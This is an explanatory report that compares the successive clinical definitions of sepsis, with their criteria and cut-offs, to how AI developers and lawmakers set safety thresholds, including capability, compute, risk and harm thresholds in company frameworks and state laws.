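# How doctors defined and redefined sepsis, and what that shows about setting AI safety thresholds

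## Sepsis, its successive definitions, and AI safety thresholds

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. It is the main cause of death from infection, and in 2011 it accounted for more than $20 billion of US hospital costs, about 5% of the total. Since 1991, three groups of specialists have defined the term and specified which patients it covers. Their definitions have influenced who enters drug trials and who gets urgent treatment.

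Like the doctors who define sepsis, companies that build advanced AI systems and the lawmakers who regulate them must now decide in advance which signs of danger should trigger extra precautions, when nobody can measure the danger itself. The comparison is this report's own; people writing about sepsis weren't considering AI safety, and vice versa.

### From infection to shock

An infection begins when bacteria, viruses or fungi multiply in the body, for example in the lungs or bladder. The immune system usually contains them, with some fever and a fast pulse. In sepsis, the immune response goes wrong and organs far from the infection begin to fail. The kidneys may stop clearing waste, or the patient may become confused. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, put the risk of dying in hospital at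 roughly 10% for patients with a suspected infection and even modest organ failure, compared with 8.1% for a serious type of heart attack.

Septic shock is the most severe form of sepsis. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs get too little blood. Doctors first give fluid through a vein. If the pressure stays low, they add vasopressors, drugs that raise it by tightening the blood vessels. They also measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when cells are under stress, often because they lack oxygen. Under the 2016 criteria, a patient is in septic shock if, after enough fluid, the patient both still needs vasopressors to keep the average arterial pressure at 65 millimetres of mercury or more and has a lactate level above 2 millimoles per litre. More than 40% of such patients die in hospital.

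No blood test can show whether a patient has sepsis. Doctors seldom have laboratory proof of an infection when they start treatment, and even after all the tests are in, only 30% to 40% of cases have a positive culture. Fever and a fast heartbeat are no more conclusive, because many hospital patients have such signs, including some who never develop an infection, and an injury or an inflamed pancreas can cause much the same reaction. A conclusive test would have to measure the body's faulty response to infection, and Singer and colleagues concede that no current clinical measure reflects it. In their own data, they had to infer even the infection from what hospital staff did, counting a patient as possibly infected if someone had sent a body fluid for culture and given antibiotics.

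### Definition, criteria and cut-off

Nobody can observe sepsis directly, so the specialists had to describe it and then find something else to measure. A definition states what the condition is. The 2016 definition is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a "dysregulated" response to infection, which nobody can apply at a bedside. Criteria are the measurable signs doctors use to decide whether a patient meets the definition. The 2016 task force chose the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4, for a total between 0 and 24. The cut-off is the value at which a patient starts to count as having sepsis, here a rise of 2 points.

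A hypothetical patient with pneumonia has had no earlier organ trouble, so her score starts at zero. Her platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, have dropped to 120,000 per microlitre, which is below the score's cutoff of 150,000 and gives her 1 point. Her creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys should clear, is 1.1 milligrams per decilitre and adds nothing. By these criteria she does not have sepsis. In the evening her creatinine reaches 1.2, which adds a second point, and she now meets the criteria for sepsis, though her kidneys have barely changed since the morning. Experts chose the score's cutoffs, including 150,000 and 1.2, by agreement.

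The same task force offered a quicker prompt, called qSOFA, for ambulances and ordinary wards, where laboratory results may be hours away. Its three signs are fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, and any two of them should lead a doctor to look for failing organs.

Definition and criteria can change separately, as the dates below show. The earliest document, the *American College of Chest Physicians/Society of Critical Care Medicine Consensus Conference* (1992), came out of a meeting near Chicago in August 1991. The numbered names date from 2016, when the task force adopted software-style numbering to show that it expected further revisions.

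| Meeting | Published | Name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1992 | Sepsis-1 | Sepsis is infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation (the SIRS criteria) |
| 2001 | 2003 | Sepsis-2 | The 1991 concepts stay, with a longer list of diagnostic signs |
| 2014–2015 | 2016 | Sepsis-3 | Sepsis is organ dysfunction from a faulty response to infection, marked by a SOFA rise of 2 or more |

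The SIRS criteria are an abnormal temperature, a fast heart rate, fast breathing and an abnormal white cell count. Someone with influenza, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 95 had sepsis under Sepsis-1, but has it under Sepsis-3 only if their organs are also failing.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Every cut-off produces two kinds of mistake, and moving it to reduce one kind tends to increase the other. To illustrate this with an invented group of 1,000 infected patients, suppose we know for certain that 100 have sepsis and 900 do not, though no hospital could know this. A made-up score gives each patient between 0 and 4 points.

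| Doctors flag patients who score | Cases flagged | Cases missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 95 | 5 | 450 | 95% | 50% |
| 2 or more | 80 | 20 | 180 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 or more | 50 | 50 | 54 | 50% | 94% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 9 | 20% | 99% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, which at a cut-off of 2 is 80 of the 100. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, which is 720 of the 900. Raising the cut-off from 2 to 3 spares 126 patients a false alarm but misses 30 more who have sepsis, or about four fewer false alarms for each additional missed case. Whether the higher cut-off is better depends on how much worse it is to overlook sepsis than to give someone unnecessary antibiotics, which people have to decide because it can't be calculated from these figures.

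The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the score as a whole, independently of any cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. Pairing each of the 100 patients who have sepsis with each of the 900 who do not gives 90,000 pairs. The AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Here it is 0.86, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. Moving the cut-off changes the sensitivity and specificity but not the AUROC, which only a better score can raise.

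The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is. At the cut-off of 2, 80 of the 260 flagged patients have sepsis, a little under a third. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 correct flags and 198 false ones.

In real studies, researchers cannot fill in the column of true cases, so Singer and colleagues checked, among other things, how well each score ranked patients who died in hospital above those who survived. In intensive care, SOFA reached an AUROC of 0.74 and the SIRS criteria 0.64. These results are useful, but they measure how well the scores predict death, which differs from detecting sepsis because many people with sepsis recover and some infected patients die of something else.

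### If-then commitments

A doctor who finds sepsis is supposed to start treatment promptly. The closest equivalent in AI safety is the if-then commitment, which requires safeguard Y to be in place if a model can do X. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide an amateur through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer must ensure that users cannot reliably get that help, and must make it very hard for terrorists to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must delay release or further development. Such commitments are a key part of AI companies' safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published frameworks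 after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

Whether an AI model meets the threshold's condition is also hard to observe. The most direct test would be to give some amateurs the model, withhold it from others, tell both groups to make and release the weapon, and see who succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly rely on easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these tests is probably no substitute for an expert.

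Tests of AI models can make both kinds of mistake seen in the invented ward. A model may look harmless because the testers did not prompt it well or give it the right tools, which is a missed case. Or it may look dangerous because it memorised similar questions during training, which is a false alarm. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes one remedy, a "buffer", in which developers act when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, without waiting until it is clearly there. Like the low cut-off in the table above, this means accepting more false alarms.

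### Four kinds of AI threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the European Union's AI Act as an example. Under the Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and its provider then takes on stricter duties. Developers can forecast that figure early on, but it is a crude guide to danger, since better methods can make a small model hazardous and many large models may be benign. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends compute as a first filter at best in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

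Most company frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's planned response is ASL-3 protections, which include security controls and automatic filters on the model's use. The policy's first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The current version separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

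A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm together. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) offers the pattern "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year", without giving values for X and Y. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies did not appear to have clear limits of this sort.

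The closest current example may be Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The threshold, which also lacks a figure, depends on whether a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues propose to calculate one. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the result of the same calculation without AI. With invented numbers, 1,000 attempts a year at $5 million per success, a model that raised the success rate from 1% to 2% would add $50 million of expected harm. The inputs are hard to estimate, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own parameter values as illustrative. They also point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's "High" cyber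 level, which depends on what the model can do, without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Similarly, the influenza patient has sepsis by one set of criteria and not by another.

A harm threshold defines how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic, but not how probable it must be before anyone acts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic used the same figures in a draft proposal for federal law, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

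### Acting through a stand-in

Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because estimates of risk are still too unreliable. The sepsis task force similarly described the danger in terms that nobody could measure, then picked a score that people could measure. The two fields are comparable because people in both respond to an uncertain danger by measuring a substitute for it that can be wrong.

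A recent dispute over one of Anthropic's capability thresholds shows the same three layers in AI. The definition is AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research. For one of the two ways to meet it, the criterion is the pace of improvement in AI capabilities, and the cut-off is a doubling of that pace, with AI plausibly responsible for much of it. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to private data, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had already crossed the line. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR worked out a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". A figure so close to the cut-off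 raises the same problem as the patient with a creatinine of 1.1. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

Writers on AI thresholds look more often to aviation and nuclear power than to sepsis. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a discussion in which participants saw difficulties with those comparisons, because AI systems keep changing, have many uses and come with little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. Sepsis is arguably closer to AI in that its specialists were also defining something they only partly understood. It is much further from AI in the data available, because the 2016 task force could test its criteria on the records of 148,907 patients with suspected infection, many of whom had died. AI developers have no comparable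 record of catastrophes against which to check a cut-off.

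## Stating what the threshold is meant to detect

### The 1991 conference

The specialists who met near Chicago in August 1991 worked from published research and expert testimony, without the large hospital databases that the 2016 task force could search. According to the *American College of Chest Physicians/Society of Critical Care Medicine Consensus Conference*, their goal was to define "sepsis" and "organ failure" precisely. They redefined some terms and discarded others, but some confusion remained. In 2016 Singer and colleagues still found people using "sepsis" and "severe sepsis" interchangeably, and they considered "septicemia" too narrow and "sepsis syndrome" redundant.

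Vague terms are a particular problem in drug trials, which need a rule for who may enter. A placebo-controlled trial published in 1991, for example, tested HA-1A, an antibody against a bacterial toxin, in patients with certain blood infections and septic shock. If another team uses a different entry rule and gets a different result, nobody can tell whether the drug or the choice of patients explains the difference. The conference participants therefore also recommended methods for testing new therapies, and many trials based their entry rules on the conference's definitions.

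They built those definitions on inflammation, the body's general reaction to infection or injury. They called the reaction systemic inflammatory response syndrome, or SIRS, when it spread through the whole body. A patient had SIRS if at least two of four signs were present.

| Sign | Counts if |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Above 38°C or below 36°C |
| Heart rate | Above 90 beats a minute |
| Breathing | Above 20 breaths a minute, or a carbon dioxide pressure in the blood below 32 millimetres of mercury |
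| White blood cells | Above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature cells |

None of these signs requires an infection. Someone who has just run for a bus may have two of them, a pulse of 120 and a breathing rate of 25 breaths a minute. SIRS became sepsis only when an infection caused it, and the 1991 terms then described sepsis of increasing severity. Suppose a woman with pneumonia has a temperature of 38.6°C and a pulse of 104 at noon, so she has sepsis. By evening her kidneys are failing, and she has severe sepsis. During the night her blood pressure drops and stays low although her doctors have given her fluid, and she has septic shock. Each definition includes the criteria for the one before, so a patient without two signs of inflammation could not, strictly speaking, have any of the three conditions.

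### "Adequate" fluid

The 1992 definition of septic shock was "sepsis-induced hypotension persisting despite adequate fluid resuscitation", where hypotension means low blood pressure. The participants did not settle how much fluid is adequate, although the diagnosis depends on it. A doctor who stops after one litre may diagnose shock in a patient whose blood pressure would have recovered after two.

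Shankar-Hari, Bertolini and colleagues examined this weakness in *Judging quality of current septic shock definitions and criteria* (2015), while the 2016 definitions were being prepared. They expected two observers to agree fairly well on a blood pressure or lactate level. They expected much less agreement on whether a patient had received enough fluid, or on when to start vasopressors, because doctors had no common rule for either. Low blood pressure is also an ambiguous sign, since heart failure, sedatives or tablets for high blood pressure may cause it in an infected patient.

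Statistics on septic shock varied widely. In 2012, 22% of patients with septic shock in 171 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand died in hospital, compared with 57.9% in 221 Italian units. The Australasian registry counted anyone with a coded infection whose blood pressure fell below a set level at any time in the first 24 hours, while the Italian one used the 2001 consensus criteria. Nobody could tell from these figures whether the Italian patients were sicker on arrival or had worse care. Applying different criteria to a single dataset avoids that problem. In one dataset, the proportion of patients with septic shock fell from 9.1% to 4.4% when researchers required failure of another organ as well as persistent low blood pressure, and mortality ranged from 45% to 60% depending on the criteria.

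Loose criteria can also give a false impression of progress. The death rate from septic shock had been falling for years, and Shankar-Hari and colleagues suggest that part of the fall may have come from counting milder cases. Including more patients who were always likely to survive lowers the death rate even when treatment has not improved.

The 2016 task force could only partly fix this, and its criteria still use the word "adequate". Most of its voting members agreed on a figure for low blood pressure, but Singer and colleagues concluded that they could not specify "adequate" fluid or the "need" for vasopressors, because both depend heavily on the doctor and the equipment.

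### Excess inflammation

When the 1991 participants chose four signs of inflammation, they were also relying on a theory of the disease. The prevailing view was that sepsis is uncontrolled inflammation that harms the patient and progresses in stages. If this were right, it would make sense to measure signs of inflammation, and a patient at a later stage would have a more severe case of the same illness.

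A second conference met in 2001, with 29 participants from Europe and North America. Before it began, subgroups reviewed possible signs of sepsis, including markers on cells, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation, and measures of blood clotting. The participants concluded that the SIRS criteria were too sensitive and non-specific. They also found that doctors could not use the definitions to precisely grade a patient's response to infection or predict its course.

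Yet they kept the 1991 concepts. Singer and colleagues explain that the group offered no alternative because it lacked supporting evidence. To justify a new rule based on plausible markers, the participants would have had to show that it picked out the right patients, and they had no conclusive test for sepsis to check it against. A change would probably also have made new trials harder to compare with old ones. So they published a longer list of signs and a hypothetical scheme for the future, called PIRO, which would grade patients by predisposition, infection, response and organ dysfunction. The SIRS criteria remained in use for another 15 years.

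The 2001 complaint was about false alarms. In 2015, Kaukonen and colleagues published evidence of missed cases. They studied patients admitted to intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand with infection and new organ failure, and found that about 12% had fewer than two SIRS signs. Singer and colleagues add that these patients had long illnesses, with substantial complications and deaths. An invented example is a man of 80 with a kidney infection, a temperature of 36.8°C, a pulse of 84, a normal white cell count and 22 breaths a minute. His breathing rate is his only SIRS sign, so under the 1991 rules he has neither sepsis nor severe sepsis, even if his kidneys and liver are failing. A drug trial that applied those rules strictly would exclude him.

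Calling him a missed case is somewhat circular. Kaukonen and colleagues selected patients by infection and organ failure, so their result counts against the SIRS criteria only for someone who already thinks organ failure matters more than inflammation. But the 1991 participants had themselves treated organ failure as a mark of the more serious condition, and their definitions had no category for a patient with infection and organ failure who didn't meet the SIRS criteria.

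No change of cut-off could have solved both problems. Requiring three signs would have reduced the false alarms but excluded more patients like the man of 80, while requiring one would have included him along with a large share of the patients in any hospital. Singer and colleagues point out that fever and a raised white cell count may be an appropriate response to infection, and often a useful one. These signs therefore do not show that the response has become dangerous.

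By 2016 researchers had also found that sepsis both promotes and suppresses inflammation from early on. It alters hormones, clotting, the nervous system and the way cells use energy as well. Organs could fail severely without many of their cells dying, which is hard to explain if inflammation is simply destroying tissue. The 2016 task force said that the old theory focused too much on inflammation and that the idea of a steady progression from sepsis to shock was misleading.

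The SOFA score predicted deaths among infected patients much better than the SIRS criteria did in intensive care, but only slightly better outside it, where the AUROCs were 0.79 for SOFA and 0.76 for SIRS. Switching from SIRS to SOFA would therefore have done little to improve predictions of death on an ordinary ward. The stronger argument for the change was that the task force no longer believed that inflammation was what doctors were trying to detect.

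### The 2016 wording

The task force separated the definition of sepsis from the criteria for it, which the 1991 participants had combined. It defined sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", where the host is the patient. The members wanted the definition to describe what sepsis "is", even where the biology is poorly understood. They defined septic shock as a subset of sepsis in which circulatory and cellular abnormalities are severe enough to raise the risk of death substantially. The 2001 participants had described septic shock as acute circulatory failure, without including cellular abnormalities.

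The new wording made the term "severe sepsis" redundant, because sepsis itself now means life-threatening organ dysfunction. Most of what doctors had called severe sepsis is now called sepsis, and what they had called sepsis without organ failure is again called an infection. The SIRS signs kept a smaller role as possible clues that a patient has an infection.

The task force wrote that the criteria would ideally identify all three elements of the definition: infection, the host response and organ dysfunction. The 2016 criteria cover only infection and organ dysfunction, since nothing measures the faulty response. The omission is awkward because that response distinguishes sepsis from an infection in someone whose organs are failing for another reason.

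A patient with pneumonia can meet the criteria for sepsis without meeting the definition. Suppose a patient breathing 30% oxygen has an oxygen pressure of 80 millimetres of mercury in the blood. SOFA grades the lungs by dividing the pressure by the fraction of oxygen, which gives 267, and anything below 300 scores 2 points. If the patient's lungs were healthy before, this result alone meets the criteria. But local damage from the bacteria in the lungs could account for the low oxygen. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that some infections impair an organ locally without provoking the dysregulated response in the rest of the body that the definition requires.

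At least the mismatch is now visible. The 1991 approach defined sepsis as an infection plus two signs of inflammation, so a doctor who thought the signs were misleading had no agreed description of the disease to check them against. After 2016, critics could accept the definition but criticize the score. Singer and colleagues invited such criticism by calling for future versions to use an updated SOFA score or a better one.

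Doctors have long lacked a direct measure of the faulty response. Nunnally, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *The Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, reported that decades of research on biological markers had produced neither a specific diagnosis nor more precise entry criteria for trials. Even the presence of infection is often uncertain. In one later analysis, about 30% of patients with a sepsis-like illness had only a "possible" infection. Nunnally and colleagues also describe research that sorted sepsis patients into four groups, including one whose patients were older, sicker and more likely to die. When researchers used computer models to change the mix of patients in several well-known trials, the results changed significantly. The 2016 definition may therefore cover several conditions that respond differently to treatment, which better wording alone could not reveal.

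### Three companies' biological thresholds

The sepsis record raises the question of whether an AI developer's threshold describes a danger, a sign of danger, or both. Biological weapons are a good test because the large companies have all written thresholds for them and worry about similar events. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found slight variations on one core idea in six companies' frameworks. The idea is that a model becomes a concern when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use biological threats, compared with other available resources.

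The table compares Anthropic's two thresholds with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company was still applying its framework in August 2026. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

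| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Harm described | Danger or sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and use them | Potentially catastrophic damage | Both, in one sentence |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | Design and use a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Both, in one passage |
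| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create known biological or chemical threats | More frequent terror attacks by non-state groups | Both, listed separately |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; working alone, make a regulated or new one | Possibly millions of deaths | Both, listed separately |
| Google, tracked level | Attackers with low to medium resources | Unspecified, within "reference scenarios" | "Significant but not severe" | Mainly the danger |
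| Google, critical level | Attackers with low to medium resources | Unspecified, within "reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" | Mainly the danger |

OpenAI's layout is the closest to the 2016 sepsis definitions because it lists the capability in one column and the harm that the company thinks could follow in the next. So a critic can agree that terrorism by amateurs is the danger and still argue that help for novices is a poor sign of it, perhaps because most amateurs would fail in the laboratory anyway. Anthropic combines the ability and the harm, which makes it harder to tell which of them determines whether a model meets the threshold. For example, a model might clearly help students make a weapon while experts disagree about whether the weapon could do catastrophic damage.

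Google describes its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. But the biological level identifies the capability only by its result, extra harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google has developed specific scenarios for judging this, but its framework does not describe them. This wording does not commit Google to one theory of how an attack would happen, so the company can change the scenarios as it learns more. However, an outsider who has a model's test results still has no published sign to compare them with.

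In the sepsis analogy, OpenAI's capability column would correspond to the criteria. A laboratory can measure a sepsis criterion such as a platelet count directly, but an AI capability has to be inferred from test results, and the capability is itself a proxy for a danger. The Frontier Model Forum lists tasks that could indicate the capability, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol or helping someone acquire materials, and says it is still unclear what combination of evidence is enough. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument in each case and concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good one.

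OpenAI also handles unmeasurable dangers differently from the sepsis task force, which kept the dysregulated response in its definition although it had no way to measure it. To become one of OpenAI's "Tracked Categories", a danger must be plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and the company must be able to measure the capability behind it. Areas that don't meet these conditions become "Research Categories", where OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons. This rule is more practical for running tests, but a real danger that is hard to measure will start out with less scrutiny.

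### Expertise as the barrier

Like the SIRS criteria, the biological thresholds rest on a theory. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing them. To meet the threshold, a model would have to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The team it helps might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from top programmes. If a lack of knowledge is what holds such a team back, a model that supplies that knowledge is dangerous.

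The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough for an attack, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. If those are harder to get than the information, a model could cross the threshold and add little to the danger, a false alarm like those the SIRS criteria produced. The Forum therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

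The thresholds could also miss a model that helps trained microbiologists make a known agent faster but is of little use to beginners. Such a model would not meet OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns novices, and it would meet the Critical one only if the threat were new or the model could do the work alone. In May 2025 the Forum found full agreement only on the need to measure help for low-skilled attackers, though Microsoft's framework at the time had a "medium" level for roughly this case. The gap may be small in practice, since a model that good would probably help beginners too. Still, the case resembles that of the man of 80, whose illness was serious but did not follow the expected path. Kaukonen and colleagues could find such patients in hospital records, whereas a developer has to imagine attacks that have not happened.

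### "Significant" help

AI thresholds also contain terms as vague as "adequate" fluid. The Frontier Model Forum observes that every company qualifies the help a model gives with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Developers must judge when help has become significant, and the Forum warns that this may make it difficult to compare companies' findings. The Australian and Italian shock statistics give a fair idea of how much the findings of two careful organisations can differ.

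What a threshold detects also depends on what the model's help is compared with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a baseline without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon, as of May 2025, used whatever other research and tools were publicly available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur has a 1% chance of making a weapon with 2021 tools, 4% with the AI models already on the market, and 5% with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as it was with 2021 tools, but only a quarter more likely than with the models already on the market. It could therefore cross a threshold under the first comparison but not the second.

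The Forum sees a case for each approach. If the baseline keeps moving, each new model may look like a small step, and the total danger can grow without any model crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline year prevents this but becomes less informative as the world changes. After a decade, almost any model would look like a large improvement on 2021, including one that gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Sepsis-3 has a similar difficulty on a smaller scale, since doctors measure the rise in SOFA from a starting score they may have to assume.

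### How much harm is catastrophic

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their harm thresholds at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds describe a danger, and a court could use them to decide whether a past event was large enough to count. They do not help a developer recognise beforehand which model might cause such an event. For that, the developer needs a sign, such as a capability of the model.

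The companies' frameworks came first, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for both laws, but the companies use their terms for much larger harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even if that means only 2,000 people or $200 billion, it is 40 times the legal figure for people and 200 times the one for money. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic gives no number and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Google gives no number for "severe" either.

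Both Anthropic and OpenAI deal with legal requirements in separate documents. Anthropic's policy refers readers to compliance frameworks for laws such as SB 53, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's own framework may define catastrophic risk differently. There are reasons for this, since a company may want to concentrate its strongest precautions on the worst outcomes while a legislature wants to hear about smaller ones. But the same words now have two meanings within one company. An attack that killed 200 people and did $3 billion in damage would be well over the harm threshold in both states. It would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and probably of Anthropic's definition of catastrophe. An outsider could not tell from Google's wording whether the attack would qualify.

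## Choosing the measurement and the cut-off

Once the 2016 task force had agreed on what sepsis is, it needed signs that doctors could measure and a rule for how abnormal those signs had to be. The specialists of 1991 and 2001 had chosen these by discussion, but this time a research team that included several task force members tested candidate criteria on hospital records.

### Building qSOFA

Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, began with 1.3 million adult visits and stays at 12 hospitals in southwestern Pennsylvania between 2010 and 2012. They kept the 148,907 in which the patient had both a culture and antibiotics, which they took as a sign that staff suspected an infection. The antibiotics had to follow the culture within 72 hours, or the culture had to follow the antibiotics within 24 hours.

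Since nobody knew which of these patients had sepsis, Seymour and colleagues compared the scores with deaths in hospital, assuming that infected patients die far more often if they have sepsis. About 4% of the patients died. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a broader outcome, either death or at least three days in intensive care, and got similar results.

The researchers then split the records at random into two halves. They built a new score on one half and tested it against existing scores on the other. A score usually looks better on the patients it was built from than on other patients, because it partly fits chance patterns in their data.

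To build the score, Seymour and colleagues first turned each measurement into a yes-or-no sign by choosing a cut-off. For breathing rate, the cut-off was 22 breaths a minute or more. In the first half of the records, 2,496 of the 3,172 patients who died (79%) had a rate that high, as did 37% of the survivors. A perfect cut-off would catch 100% of the deaths and 0% of the survivors, which is the top left corner of the ROC plot. They chose the cut-off whose point on the ROC curve was closest to that corner. For 22 breaths, the distance is the square root of 0.21² + 0.37², or about 0.43. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cut-off of 30 caught 40% of the deaths and 8% of the survivors. Its distance would be about 0.61, so they would choose 22 over 30.

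This calculation contains a judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters. The formula gives a percentage point of missed deaths the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. In these records, a percentage point is 32 people for missed deaths and 713 for false alarms. Someone who thought a missed death was 100 times as bad as a false alarm would want a different formula, and might well get a lower cut-off.

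The next step was to decide which signs to keep. The candidates included 21 bedside and laboratory criteria from the 2001 conference. Adding signs almost always makes a model fit its own data a little better, so Seymour and colleagues used a standard formula that charges for each one, the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, n is the number of patients, and L is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the deaths and survivals that happened. A lower total is better. With 74,453 patients, ln(n) is about 11.2, so a new sign has to raise 2 × ln(L) by more than 11.2 to lower the total. The researchers added signs one at a time and stopped when no further sign did so. They were left with the three signs of qSOFA, where low blood pressure means a systolic pressure of 100 or less.

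Some of these signs predicted death better than others. In the model, an altered mental state multiplied the odds of dying by 4.31, fast breathing by 3.18 and low blood pressure by 2.61. But Seymour and colleagues gave each sign one point, because a doctor can add up three points without a calculator. This loses some information, because fast breathing and low blood pressure together multiply the odds by about 8.3, and fast breathing with an altered mental state by about 13.7, yet both pairs score 2.

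The task force also relaxed one of the cut-offs. In the statistical model, a mental state counted as altered at 13 or less on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 to 15. A score below 15 predicted death about as well and was easier to check, so the task force used that instead.

### A breathing rate of 22 or 30

Five months later, the journal that had published the study printed two critical letters. Seymour and colleagues had said they wanted signs that made biological sense, but in one of the letters, Gerdin and Baker doubted that the method's cut-off of 22 breaths a minute was more plausible than the more usual 30. They also worried that searching through so many possibilities, in data mostly from one country, could turn up false patterns.

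Seymour and Angus, replying for the research team, said that 22 was simply the cut point that explained the most in the model. They defended the three signs as biologically plausible, but they had started without a theory about which criteria would do best.

The cut-off of 22 breaths a minute doesn't mark any particular change in the body. It depends on the patients studied, the choice of death as the outcome, and the formula for balancing missed cases against false alarms. Still, doctors' familiarity with a cut-off of 30 didn't make that number any better founded. Nunnally and colleagues similarly criticize the blood pressure cut-off of 90 in the 1991 and 2001 definitions of septic shock as arbitrary. An advantage of 22 is that anyone with similar records can repeat the calculation and check the result.

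### "Two or more"

Seymour and colleagues compared the new score with SIRS, SOFA and a more complicated organ-failure score called LODS, which runs from 0 to 22. For the existing scores, they used each patient's worst values from 48 hours before infection was first suspected to 24 hours after. The table gives the AUROCs for predicting death in hospital, calculated on the second half of the records.

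| Information used | In intensive care | Outside intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Patient background only | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Background and SIRS | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Background and qSOFA | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Background and SOFA | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Background and LODS | 0.75 | 0.82 |

"Background" means age, sex, race or ethnicity, and chronic illnesses. It accounts for much of the performance outside intensive care, where a model using only these factors reached 0.69.

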